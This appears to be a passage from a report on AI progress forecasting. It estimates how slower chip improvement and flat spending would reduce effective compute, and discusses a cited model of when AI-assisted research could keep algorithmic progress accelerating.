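Over ten years, slower chip progress would reduce effective compute 7.6-fold if algorithmic gains were independent, 15-fold in the middle case and 41-fold in the extreme case. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would be only slightly delayed, taking 3.1 to 3.4 years instead of 2.9, because spending keeps rising in all three cases.

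The effect is much greater in the last column, where spending is flat. A developer gains 4.5-fold a year if algorithms are independent of compute, but less than half that if they depend on it entirely. The developers on fixed budgets in Fogelson and colleagues' comparison are in this position, so the comparison may overstate how quickly they improve.

### Whether algorithms would adapt

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit that growth. The lower rows of the table treat this dependence as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. Developers who expected several times more compute each year had good reason to look for methods that work best in large runs. If compute grew more slowly, they could put more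 effort into methods that help at any size. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found, so the past exponent is a poor guide to what developers would achieve.

Slower chips could also reduce the number of experiments researchers can run, which the table leaves out. AI systems that help with research would work in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this help could keep progress accelerating with no growth in compute or human labour. In their basic model, the condition is

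a + b × c > 1,

where a is the percentage by which a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up or slows down the next improvements directly, c is the percentage by which it raises the AI's capability, and b is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability speeds up research. If ideas get harder to find, a is small, and the AI's help has to make up the difference.

If compute stopped growing, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent to keep algorithmic progress from slowing, as estimated from the available data. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9 per cent. On these rough numbers, algorithmic progress would still slow, though AI's contribution to research has been rising.
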